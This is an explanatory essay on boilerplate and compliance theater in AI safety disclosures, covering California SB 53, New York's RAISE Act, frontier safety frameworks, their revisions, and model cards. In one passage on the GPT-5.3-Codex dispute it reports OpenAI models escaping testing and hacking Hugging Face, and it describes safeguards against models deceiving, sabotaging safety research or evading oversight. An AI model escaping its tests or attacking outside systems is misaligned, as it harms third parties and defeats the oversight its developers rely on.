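# Compliance theater and boilerplate in AI safety disclosures

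## What disclosure rules ask for and how a filing can comply without informing

Mandated disclosure is a legal duty to publish information or file it with an authority, rather than to behave in a certain way. Legislators have used it for decades in securities law, mine safety and environmental planning, more recently against forced labour in supply chains, and now for artificial intelligence. Developers of the most capable models must publish safety frameworks and model reports, and carmakers must report crashes that involve automated driving. Some employers must publish bias audits, which test whether an automated hiring tool selects or scores demographic groups at different rates. These rules all rest on the assumption that someone, such as a regulator, investor, customer or journalist, will read the document and learn something from it.

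For most of a year, every public crash narrative that Tesla filed for its robotaxis in Austin, Texas, consisted of one notice, "REDACTED, MAY CONTAIN CONFIDENTIAL BUSINESS INFORMATION", according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. The company lifted the redactions in May 2026. *SGO 2021 01 Data Element Definitions*, a guide from the US road safety regulator NHTSA, lists that notice as the agency's standard marker for withheld text.

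### Boilerplate, theater and decoupling

Boilerplate is standard text that could appear in any company's filing, so readers learn little from it about the company that filed it. An invented example is "We apply safeguards proportionate to the risks our models pose," which every developer could sign. A more specific statement, such as "In March the model gave usable instructions in 4 of 200 attempts, and we delayed release by three weeks," would be true of few developers.

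Compliance theater is a broader term for activity that meets the form of a rule, or appears to, without serving the rule's purpose. It can happen in good faith, as when a lawyer reuses last year's wording because it caused no trouble, or an engineer fills in a template for a committee that never reads it.

In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan gave the standard account of how organisations get into this position. They argued that organisations adopt many formal policies because courts, funders and professional bodies expect them, whether or not the policies help with the work. When the policies get in the way of the work, as they often do, managers keep the two apart. They show visitors the manual to satisfy them, the staff carry on as before, and nobody inspects very closely. This gap between formal policy and daily practice is called decoupling.

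Lauren Edelman applied the idea to law. *Legal Ambiguity and Symbolic Structures* (1992) traced how 346 American organisations responded to civil rights law, which forbade discrimination without spelling out what employers had to do. Many set up equal-opportunity offices and wrote anti-discrimination rules, which visibly signalled attention to the law whether or not they affected hiring. Edelman expected such symbolic compliance wherever a law is ambiguous, regulates procedure more than outcomes and is weakly enforced. In *Working Law* (2016), she described how judges came to accept the offices and rules themselves as evidence that an employer had complied. She did not think the symbols were always hollow, since some people who work in equal-opportunity offices push for real change.

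### The AI laws in late 2026

Edelman's account is a reasonable place to start with the new AI statutes, because they are broad in language and mostly procedural in content. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has applied since 1 January 2026. National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) explains that the act covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Those large developers must publish a frontier AI framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risk from their most capable models. Under the statute, a catastrophe is a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

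Each new model also needs a transparency report. A smaller developer's report can be very thin, with only a release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses, and a way to contact the developer. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and say whether outside evaluators took part. According to the law firm ZwillGen, they can do all this in a model card or system card, a document released with a model that reports its intended uses, tests, limits and safeguards. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* points out that the framework must also address models that a company uses only internally. Some developers cover the same material in a risk report, a periodic assessment of the risks their models pose, including unreleased ones.

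New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was finalized in March 2026 and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Lawyers at Morrison Foerster concluded in *New York Amends the RAISE Act* that it requires the same frameworks and transparency reports as California. Illinois followed in July with SB 315, which takes effect the same day. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that SB 315 adds a new requirement for large developers to hire an independent auditor every year to check their compliance. Latham & Watkins note that this requirement begins only in 2028.

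The European Union's AI Act reaches more companies. It applies to providers of general-purpose models, with extra duties for models that pose "systemic risk", and providers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of nine state, European and voluntary schemes by the Center for Strategic and International Studies, adds that the European rules have a lower computing threshold and cover a wider set of harms, including infrastructure disruption and violations of rights.

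| Law | Who it covers | What they publish | What they file with an authority | Who enforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 (in force) | Developers above 10^26 operations; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Framework; transparency report for each model | Critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | State attorney general |
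| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; fullest duties on large ones | Same two documents as California | Ownership statement; incidents within 72 hours | State attorney general, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services |
| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027) | Frontier developers; fullest duties above $500 million revenue | Framework; transparency reports; redacted audit reports from 2028 | Incidents within 72 or 24 hours; periodic risk summaries | State attorney general |
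| EU AI Act and code of practice (model duties since August 2025) | Providers of general-purpose models; extra duties for systemic risk | Summary of training data; under the code, summaries of frameworks and model reports where needed | Technical documentation on request; under the code, full frameworks, model reports and serious incidents | European Commission, through its AI Office |

All three state laws require developers to report any "critical safety incident." In New York, developers will send their reports to the Department of Financial Services, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. According to the Illinois Senate Democrats, reports in Illinois go to the emergency management agency and the attorney general. The public will not see the reports directly, but California's Office of Emergency Services will begin publishing anonymised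 annual summaries by January 2027.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on how to implement SB 53, explains the reasoning behind the law's design. AI changes so fast that early rules may entrench bad policy, but waiting may leave people exposed. So the state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices, makes them disclose the evidence, and has public bodies check it. John Bailey also defends mandated transparency in *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, as the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. The California Legislature was more guarded about what transparency could achieve, and stated in *California SB 53* (2025) that collective safety would also depend on developers taking due care.

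### Why silence ought to give a company away

Economists once had a reason to think disclosure laws were hardly necessary. In 1981, Sanford Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Paul Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News* separately showed that, under certain conditions, companies with good news will disclose it, which forces all the others to disclose too.

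Suppose three developers sell products worth 100, 50 and 30 to a well-informed buyer, safety included. Buyers know the three values but not which product has which, so they pay what they expect a product to be worth. If all three developers keep quiet, each product sells for the average, 60. The developer with the best product can get 100 by publishing its test results, so it does. Buyers then know that each remaining product is worth either 50 or 30, and they lower their offer to 40. The middle developer now does better by publishing too, and sells at 50. Buyers can infer that the last product is worth 30, so they offer 30. This is the "unraveling" result, in which all the information comes out without anyone compelling disclosure.

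The argument depends on several conditions, the most obvious being that buyers can rely on what a developer publishes. If nobody can check the claims, the developer worth 30 will publish a report as favorable as the one from the developer worth 100. Buyers who understand this will ignore all three reports and go back to paying 60. The best developer then gains nothing from its careful report and may not write one the next year. Verification by someone outside the company with access to the evidence would prevent this. According to CSIS, legislators in California and New York both considered requiring outside evaluation but removed the requirement before passage, leaving developers to state only whether they had used an evaluator.

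The cost of publishing breaks the chain at a different point. Suppose publishing takes 25 from any developer's earnings, through staff time or secrets that rivals can use. The best developer still publishes, because it keeps 75, more than the 60 it would get by staying silent. The middle one would keep only 25, less than even the worst product fetches, so it stays silent. Buyers cannot tell the two silent developers apart, so they pay each 40. Robert Verrecchia's *Discretionary Disclosure* (1983) gives the general result that, when disclosure has a cost, every company below a certain cut-off stays silent.

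Liability has a similar effect, but it mainly discourages developers from disclosing faults. The developer worth 100 has few to report. The middle one would have to list the tests its model failed, and a plaintiff's lawyer might later read that list to a jury. If its own lawyers put the expected cost at 25, it stays silent for the same reason as before, even though publishing has no other cost. The law can also encourage disclosure by punishing omissions. For instance, it can require executive certification, in which a named senior officer signs a statement that the filing is accurate and faces personal penalties if it is not.

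Buyers also have to notice silence and treat it as a bad sign. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin tested this with a laboratory experiment in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (2021). Participants who held a secret number could reveal it truthfully or stay silent, and others had to guess it. Those with low numbers often stayed silent, and the guessers were not suspicious enough of them. But suspicion can also mislead. Waymo and other robotaxi operators published full crash narratives while Tesla withheld its own, which by the unraveling logic implied that Tesla's record was the worst of the group. When Tesla's narratives came out, Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the fault of Tesla's system.

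A legal mandate can make these problems worse, even though it removes the option of silence. When disclosure is voluntary, the weakest developer stands out because it has published nothing. If the law requires a document from everyone but accepts almost any text, the weakest developer will file one too and no longer stand out.

### Five routes to an empty filing

Vague wording is the easiest way to comply without informing. SB 53 requires large developers to describe in a framework how they handle catastrophic risk, but Ziosi and colleagues say that California, as it implements the law, must still settle how much detail the framework needs. New York's incident reports can also be brief, and the required contents listed in IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* do not include the cause. A report must give the date, the reason the event qualifies,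 whether it involved internal use of a model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened.

California's law even gives developers a reason to write vaguely. The attorney general can seek penalties from a large developer that breaks its own framework. If a developer promises to halt deployment when a model passes a stated score on a stated test, the attorney general can prove a breach if it deploys anyway, but a promise to "take appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. Making the frameworks enforceable therefore makes precise promises riskier, especially for developers that would otherwise have committed to the most.

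Definitions can also let a company comply without informing anyone. Every incident rule has a reporting threshold, the level of harm or set of conditions above which an event must be reported, and a company with a serious event just below it can file nothing and still comply in full. According to IRMI, New York's definition excludes deceptive behaviour that a model shows in a test designed to provoke it. This exclusion is sensible because developers run such tests to find bad behaviour and would otherwise have to report what they found as safety incidents. But an outsider who sees no reports can't tell whether there were no events or only events that didn't meet the definition.

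Redaction means removing parts of a filing before publication, usually to protect trade secrets or security. SB 53 allows it for both of those reasons, and also for public safety and national security. Under the federal crash-reporting order, companies may claim confidentiality for three fields: the software version, whether the car was within its intended operating conditions, and the narrative, according to Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems*. Two of those fields are central to the report's purpose. In another case of redaction, Tesla's public reply to 21 questions from the regulator about its Cybercab contained no information, Rivers (2026) reported in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards*. Redaction differs from vagueness in that the regulator normally holds the full text, which may be informative even when the public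 version is not.

Companies can also file late, or not at all. By September 2025 NHTSA had opened an inquiry into Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened "several months or more" earlier, according to the agency's *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Late reports can be identified by their dates. A missing report is much harder to catch, because someone has to learn of the event from another source, such as a police record, a news story or an employee, and then notice that the file has no entry for it. The number of filings is therefore a poor measure of how well a disclosure law works, since a low count can result from either good conduct or non-compliance.

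The last way to comply without informing is to describe process instead of results. A developer can truthfully report that experts tested a model over six weeks, that a committee reviewed their findings and that senior managers approved the release, yet leave out what the experts found. Algorithmic impact assessments, which are structured reviews of an automated system's likely effects, usually done before its use, can be written the same way. Describing only process is reasonable in a framework, because a framework is an account of procedure and SB 53 requires results in the transparency report instead. It becomes a problem when the transparency report also omits the results or reduces them to a sentence saying that the risk was acceptable.

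### Measuring boilerplate

Calling a document empty is a judgement, and researchers have looked for ways to make it less subjective, mostly with company annual reports as their material. One common method compares texts by their words. The researcher counts how often each word occurs in two filings, treats each set of counts as a vector, and computes the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (A · B) / (|A| × |B|)

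The score is 0 when two filings share no words and 1 when they use the same words in the same proportions. If one filing uses "risk", "test" and "review" 3, 1 and 2 times, and another uses them 0, 4 and 1 times, the top of the fraction is 6 and the bottom is √14 × √17, so the score is about 0.39. Tesla's redacted narratives would score 1 against each other.

Researchers compare filings across companies to find text that everybody uses, and across years to find text that a company never updates. In *Large-Sample Evidence on Firms' Year-over-Year MD&A Modifications* (2011), Stephen Brown and Jennifer Wu Tucker made the year-to-year comparison for the section of American annual reports where managers discuss their results. Companies whose business had changed more also changed their text more, so the section did carry information. Over time, though, the sections grew longer and changed less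 from year to year. In *Textual Analysis and International Financial Reporting* (2015), Mark Lang and Lorien Stice-Lawrence measured boilerplate more directly, as the share of a report's words in sentences containing very common four-word phrases.

Ole-Kristian Hope, Danqi Hu and Hai Lu measured specificity in *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (2016). They used software to count dates, percentages, sums of money, and names of people, places and organisations, then divided by the length of the text. Investors reacted more strongly to filings with more of these details. To score completeness, graders mark each item on a checklist as present or absent, with the items taken from the rule or from a list of what a good document would contain. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Rishi Bommasani and colleagues launched in 2023, scores AI developers on 100 such items.

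Companies can easily manipulate all of these measures, and some mislead even when no one is trying to. A company that has changed nothing has good reason to repeat last year's text, and its high similarity score would then be accurate. A filing can be full of dates and proper names that have no bearing on safety. Checklists give a heading with one bland sentence under it as much credit as a page of test data, unless the graders also score quality, which reintroduces subjective judgement. Language models make the similarity measure even less reliable, because a company can use one to reword last year's text in seconds without adding a fact. The more convincing studies therefore compare the text with outside evidence, such as a share price, an inspection record or a later accident.

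### What can be said for standard text and secrecy

Some uniformity is useful. A nutrition label works because every packet has the same headings in the same order, and only the numbers differ. Now that New York has adopted California's requirements, a developer can write one framework for both states, and a reader can compare two developers' answers to the same question. Uniform content under those headings harms the reader, but similarity scores do not distinguish it very well from uniform headings.

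Lawyers also reuse standard wording out of caution rather than cynicism. Wording tested in earlier disputes has a known meaning, while a new sentence about a poorly understood AI risk may prove wrong within months. A company that publishes a frank account of its weaknesses when its rivals don't may attract lawsuits and bad press over problems the whole industry shares. It is up to the people who write the rules to change these incentives, and blaming individual drafters will not do it.

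Security is the strongest reason to withhold information. A detailed list of the attacks that get past a model's safeguards would help attackers, and a description of how a company guards its model weights would help thieves. Trade secrets are a weaker reason but sometimes a valid one. Consumer Reports, which wants the crash narratives made public, accepts that certain technical specifications may deserve protection. Washington, writing for Torque News, thinks trade secrecy doesn't justify withholding the narratives themselves, because they describe what happened on the road rather than how the software works, and because Waymo and Zoox published theirs without apparent commercial harm. That reasoning seems right for a crash in which a car is hit from behind at a red light.

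SB 53 tries to prevent dishonest redaction by requiring developers to describe what kind of material they removed and why, as far as security allows, and to keep the full version for five years. Readers can then see that something is missing, and investigators can later ask for it. When a developer writes a vague sentence instead, readers can't see that anything is missing, and there may be no fuller version for investigators to request.

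## Frontier safety frameworks under California's SB 53

SB 53 does little to stop a developer from writing vaguely, because it sets the topics a frontier AI framework must cover but leaves the content to the company. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* requires a large developer to describe how it "approaches" ten matters. Four are the core of risk management: how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what safeguards it applies when a model crosses one, how it reviews the thresholds and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house, and how it uses outside parties to assess them. The other six are how the company uses national and industry standards, updates the framework, secures model weights (the files that store a trained model), responds to safety incidents, governs itself internally, and manages the risks from its own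 use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight.

The list sets no minimum standard. A developer may set its thresholds as high as it likes, and the section doesn't specify a test that a model must pass or a level of risk that is too high. A statement such as "We consult outside experts where appropriate" would seem to satisfy the item on outside parties.

The act is stricter about what happens after publication. A large developer must "implement" and "comply with" its framework, and each violation can cost it up to $1 million. However, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) points out that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. According to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the act also provides no systematic way to check compliance,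 so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's own suspicions.

Companies may redact a framework only as much as a permitted reason requires. They must keep the full text, but the section does not require them to send it to the state. California therefore does not automatically have the redacted text, whereas federal road safety officials do have the text redacted from crash reports.

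### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The act had its first public test on 5 February 2026, five weeks after it took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework ranks dangerous capabilities as "High" or "Critical" and attaches safeguards to each rank. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) treats the model as High for cybersecurity, which OpenAI had not done with any earlier model. A model at that rank removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by running whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets by itself.

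OpenAI had no definitive evidence that the model could do this. But the model was the first to pass the company's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, which covered professional-level puzzles, real flaws in web applications, and attacks on simulated networks. OpenAI cautioned that a model could pass all three and still fall short of High, partly because the simulated networks lacked the defences and monitoring of a hardened target. Since OpenAI could no longer rule out High, it chose that rating as a precaution.

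The framework passage reproduced by The Decoder lists three requirements for a model rated High: strong security controls, safeguards against misuse for external deployment, and safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment". The misalignment safeguards are meant to stop a model from acting against its developer's intentions, for instance by deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, the watchdog group The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI did not appear to have put these safeguards in place before deployment and had therefore broken its own framework, which SB 53 forbids.

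OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied and that the Midas Project had misread the framework, though it conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". It had tried to clarify this in the system card, where it said the extra safeguards apply only when High cyber capability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability.

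The Midas Project and OpenAI disagree about whether the three requirements apply only to models with long-range autonomy. In the framework, the words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" open a sentence about the danger, which is that a model able to evade OpenAI's controls could undermine the company's efforts to manage every other risk. The three requirements follow without any condition. The Midas Project's reading is therefore closer to the text, and Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, wrote on X that he saw no ambiguity in it. OpenAI's reading also has some logic, since the danger depends on autonomy, and a company might reasonably skip a safeguard against a danger that its model doesn't pose.

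Even on OpenAI's reading, outsiders could not determine whether it had breached the requirement. The company acknowledged that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy, and it relied on proxy tests and its own experts' judgement. The Midas Project countered that an older and weaker OpenAI model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Because the requirement concerns large-scale internal deployment, a breach would also depend on how widely OpenAI's staff used the model, which the public cannot see.

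The Midas Project also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. That argument is hard for OpenAI to answer, because the duty to comply with a framework constrains a company much less if the company can settle the framework's meaning in a document published on release day. The attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The state does not appear to have announced any action over the release since then.

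OpenAI exposed itself to the complaint by rating the model High as a precaution, before it had definitive evidence. If it had waited for that evidence, the disputed requirement would not have applied. A framework that attaches burdensome duties to a rating gives the company a reason to delay the rating, and under SB 53 the company does the rating itself.

A similar argument broke out in July 2026, after an incident with rogue OpenAI models. Calvin and the Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a model OpenAI had deployed internally seemed to have reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. Calvin said the framework calls for safeguards at that level before development can continue. In August, after OpenAI models had escaped testing and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the company asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had once opposed (Constantin,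 2026). It wanted the act to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026).

### The price of a precise promise

Suppose a developer promises to finish a named safety test at least 30 days before each release, and thinks there is a 10% chance that it will miss the deadline. If the attorney general proves every miss and wins the largest possible penalty, the promise has an expected cost of

0.10 × $1,000,000 = $100,000

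The expected cost of $100,000 is an upper limit, and it falls to $20,000 if only one miss in five comes to light. A promise to finish the test "in good time" has an expected cost of almost nothing. Twenty promises as precise as the first would have an expected cost of up to $2 million, and a lawyer who looked only at that figure would delete every date and number from the draft.

Other considerations can easily outweigh the penalty. For any developer large enough to need a framework, $100,000 is less than 0.02% of annual revenue. One large customer who prefers a supplier with testable safety promises would be worth far more. Precise promises may also help a developer recruit safety-minded staff and persuade officials that they do not need to look more closely or write detailed rules themselves.

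Concern for reputation can also discourage companies from making precise commitments. The Midas Project could accuse OpenAI of a breach only because the framework contained a requirement specific enough to argue about. Anthropic had a milder problem before any law applied. Its first framework required tests every three months, and in October 2024 the company disclosed that it had completed its latest round three days late. The next version extended the interval to six months, which Anthropic said would avoid rushed, lower-quality testing. That may be a good reason, but if the company had only promised to test "regularly", it would have had no lapse to report.

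### How the frameworks score

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI tried to measure how much the frameworks commit companies to. They scored the frameworks of the 12 companies that had published one after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups of equal weight: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governing the whole process. Each framework scored between 0% and 100% on each criterion, and a firm "we will" scored higher than "we may consider".

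Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The companies did best on rules for deciding whether to proceed with a model, where ten of the 12 scored at least 50%. Seven scored zero on internal audit. All 12 scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, because they mostly used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a condition that anyone could check.

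The benchmark behind the 18% median is deliberately demanding, and young companies were unlikely to match the documentation of a nuclear plant. The scores also depend on the choice of criteria. Meta scored just above Google DeepMind here, while AI Lab Watch's rating put Google DeepMind far ahead because it included evidence beyond the frameworks. SaferAI had also helped write the framework of G42, which came third. The method gives credit for having a threshold without assessing whether it is low enough to catch a dangerous model in time.

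An imaginary company that copied the best passage on each criterion from its peers would score 54%. Much of the vagueness is therefore avoidable, since some competitor has already published something firmer. Stelling and colleagues caution that companies further from the frontier may find ambitious promises easier to publish because they face less pressure to carry them out. Anthropic and OpenAI, which have the two highest scores, are also the two companies that critics accused of breaking their word in early 2026. They attract more attention than Cohere for other reasons, but it is also harder to accuse a company of breaking its word when its framework contains few firm promises.

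Individual passages show the difference between firm and loose commitments better than totals do. G42 commits to "annual external audits to verify compliance with the Framework", so it would be in breach after a year without one. Under version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's framework, safety cases (structured arguments that a system's risk is acceptable) "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". The company would comply whether it updated every safety case or none.

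A commitment can include a number and still be hard to test. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is a model that can "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". There is no agreed unit of AI progress, and some readers could not tell whether the threshold meant faster gains in AI capabilities or more productive researchers. Anthropic specified in a later version that it meant capabilities. A dispute over whether a model had crossed the threshold would still depend on Anthropic's own estimate, just as the dispute over long-range autonomy depended on OpenAI's.

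### Changing the promise instead of keeping it

SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework at any time, so a developer can change an inconvenient promise instead of breaking it. The developer must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days of any material modification, but nobody has to approve the justification. The wording seems to let a developer change a rule, release a model under the new one, and tell the public weeks later.

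In December 2025, Anthropic became the first major developer to set out how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It did so in a new Frontier Compliance Framework and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, as a voluntary statement of best practice. Anthropic praised the act for ensuring that developers could not abandon their safety practices "quietly". But by the company's own division, SB 53 makes only the compliance framework binding, and Anthropic's better-known promises were in the Responsible Scaling Policy.

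Stelling and colleagues judged Anthropic's scaling policy to be more comprehensive than its compliance framework at the time. But by July 2026, the compliance framework listed cyberattacks, radiological and nuclear weapons, and harmful manipulation as risks, while the scaling policy's thresholds included none of these. Keeping two documents may also make a company bolder, because it can set an ambitious goal in the voluntary one without risking a fine.

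On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its scaling policy. Version 3.0 dropped the implication in earlier versions that the company would pause development or deployment if it could not keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. One reason, according to Anthropic (2026), was that its tests often could not show whether a model had crossed a threshold. In biology, for instance, its models passed most of the quick tests, which weakened the case that risk was low but did not prove it was high, and slower laboratory trials finished only after more powerful models had appeared. The company also said that governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and that one company probably could not provide some of the stronger safeguards alone. Semafor reported that an executive had told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

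Anthropic also said it had rejected the option of keeping the policy's structure but defining the higher safeguards so loosely that compliance would be easy, because it thought this would betray the policy's intent. Instead, it openly gave up the old commitments and introduced regular risk reports and a roadmap of "nonbinding but publicly-declared" goals.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund say they began with a rather negative view of the change and became more favourable. They note that a footnote to the old pause commitment already let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection, and that the company kept every safeguard already in place. They would rather see a company admit its limits than leave in place a promise it will not honour. They also worry that other developers will cite the change to weaken their own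 frameworks without adding anything in return. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers were harsher and thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Williams and Freund agree that Anthropic gave the impression that the pause was a firm promise and did not correct it, so people who took it as one had some reason to feel misled.

The rewrite was public, but its details were difficult to follow. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared the old and new texts line by line and counted 86 material changes. In its account of the revision, Anthropic identified 28 of them, referred to another 31 only in general terms, and left out 27. One of the omitted changes removed a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic usually publishes a marked-up comparison with each new version, but did not for this one.

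Zhu did the same for other developers, tracing 710 commitments through 12 revisions. Companies published some account of their changes for eight of the revisions. In those accounts, they did not specifically identify 64% of the material changes, and they left out 30% altogether. Across all 12 revisions, three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. Companies did not specifically identify 70% of the changes that weakened a commitment, compared with 52% of those that strengthened one.

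One of Google DeepMind's thresholds, for example, covered AI that speeds up AI research, "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version kept the acceleration criterion but replaced the figure and dates with "historical rates", while the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened". Zhu sees decoupling in the overall pattern, because companies display what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu does not infer intent, however. The people who write summaries may simply be more interested in the new parts.

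The 30% figure is more reliable than the 64% figure. Zhu used Claude models, made by one of the companies in the sample, for much of the initial coding and all the reliability checks. No second person coded the texts independently. The models' codes often differed on whether a company had announced a change fully or only in part, which affects the 64% figure, but they mostly matched on which changes the company had left out entirely.

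SB 53 has shown little sign so far of making revisions easier to follow. Companies did not specifically identify 60% of changes in the three revisions before the act took effect and 67% in the five after it, though eight revisions are too few to say much about the law's effect. xAI published no account of its June 2026 revision, in which Zhu counted 44 material changes. That would breach the act if xAI counts as a large developer and did not publish a justification elsewhere.

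A company can obey the rule without telling readers what changed in its framework, because the justification only has to explain why the change was made. Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. Anthropic's compliance framework comes close, itemising the changes across four versions between December 2025 and July 2026. But the company has removed the three earlier texts from its website, so readers cannot check the list against them.

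## Model cards and system cards

Developers report their test results separately from the framework, usually in a model card or system card. Model cards predate the AI laws and grew out of a concern about discrimination. Joy Buolamwini, then a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial face recognition systems failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made errors disproportionately often on darker-skinned women. Buyers could not have known this in advance, because models came with little or no information about how well they worked and for whom.

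Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, proposed that developers release each model with a one- to two-page record containing nine sections: basic details, intended use, factors that might affect performance, metrics, evaluation data, training data, results, ethical considerations, and caveats. The results mattered most, and developers were to break them down by group and by combinations of groups. For example, a smile detector that is right 95% of the time overall may still do badly on older women, and only a table by age and sex would reveal it. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that a card need not reveal proprietary training techniques, and that details of the training data "may not be possible to provide in practice".

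Leading developers now publish much longer documents about different dangers. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026), for example, covers malicious use, loss of control, and abilities relevant to weapons, hacking and manipulation. OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra is 28,000 words long, or about two hours of reading, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*, a project that turns developers' cards into trading cards. Some cards are hundreds of pages long.

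### What 32,000 cards contained

Most models come from much smaller developers. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani et al., 2024) surveyed Hugging Face, a platform where anyone can upload a model. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (43%) had a model card. The models with cards accounted for 90.5% of downloads.

The researchers measured completeness with software that searched for keywords associated with each section. A mention of CO2, for instance, counted as a section on environmental impact.

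| Section | All 32,111 cards | 100 most downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers mostly described how they had built a model and left out how well it worked and where it failed. Only 15.4% of cards had an evaluation section, and even that figure overstates how many reported results, because a section counted as filled whatever it contained. When Liang and colleagues sorted the sentences by theme, they found evaluation results in only 26.9% of these sections, so about 4% of all cards had an evaluation section with recognisable results. Among the most downloaded models, 89.2% of limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning that the model was not meant for production.

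Some boilerplate was informative. About 85% of the environmental sections matched templates from two model-building tools word for word, but the tools also tracked emissions automatically and added them to the card. Many developers would otherwise never have published these figures.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether cards affect downloads. One of them, who worked at Hugging Face, wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The team estimated the effect by taking the change in these models' average weekly downloads between the three weeks before and the three weeks after, then subtracting the change for 92 similar models that got no new card.

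Downloads of the 16 models in the later batch rose by 29.0% (95% confidence interval 10.6% to 47.5%), while the comparison group showed no significant change. Downloads of the 26 models in the earlier batch rose by 2.2%, about the same as the 2.4% rise in the comparison group. Liang and colleagues suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the earlier batch. With so few models, chance could also explain part of the larger rise in the later batch. Even if the cards attracted users, downloads don't measure whether those users read the warnings.

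Later studies found similar gaps. *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 Hugging Face cards and found that more than 90% covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing needs, while over 80% had nothing on interpretability, meaning how to explain the model's outputs. The much higher figure for evaluation does not necessarily mean that practice had improved, since the sample was small and the coding was different. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026), another study of Hugging Face, again found the largest gaps in the model-card fields.

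### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on prominent companies and scores 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four indicators cover the data, labour and computing power that went into a model, 30 cover the model and its release, and 36 cover its use and effects after release. Two human graders scored each indicator independently and agreed 89.4% of the time.

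| Company | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 64 | 95 | +31 |
| Writer | 56 | 72 | +16 |
| AI21 Labs | 75 | 66 | −9 |
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 | −5 |
| Google | 47 | 41 | −6 |
| Amazon | 41 | 39 | −2 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 | −14 |
| DeepSeek | not scored | 32 | |
| Meta | 60 | 31 | −29 |
| Alibaba | not scored | 26 | |
| Mistral | 55 | 18 | −37 |
| Midjourney | not scored | 14 | |
| xAI | not scored | 14 | |

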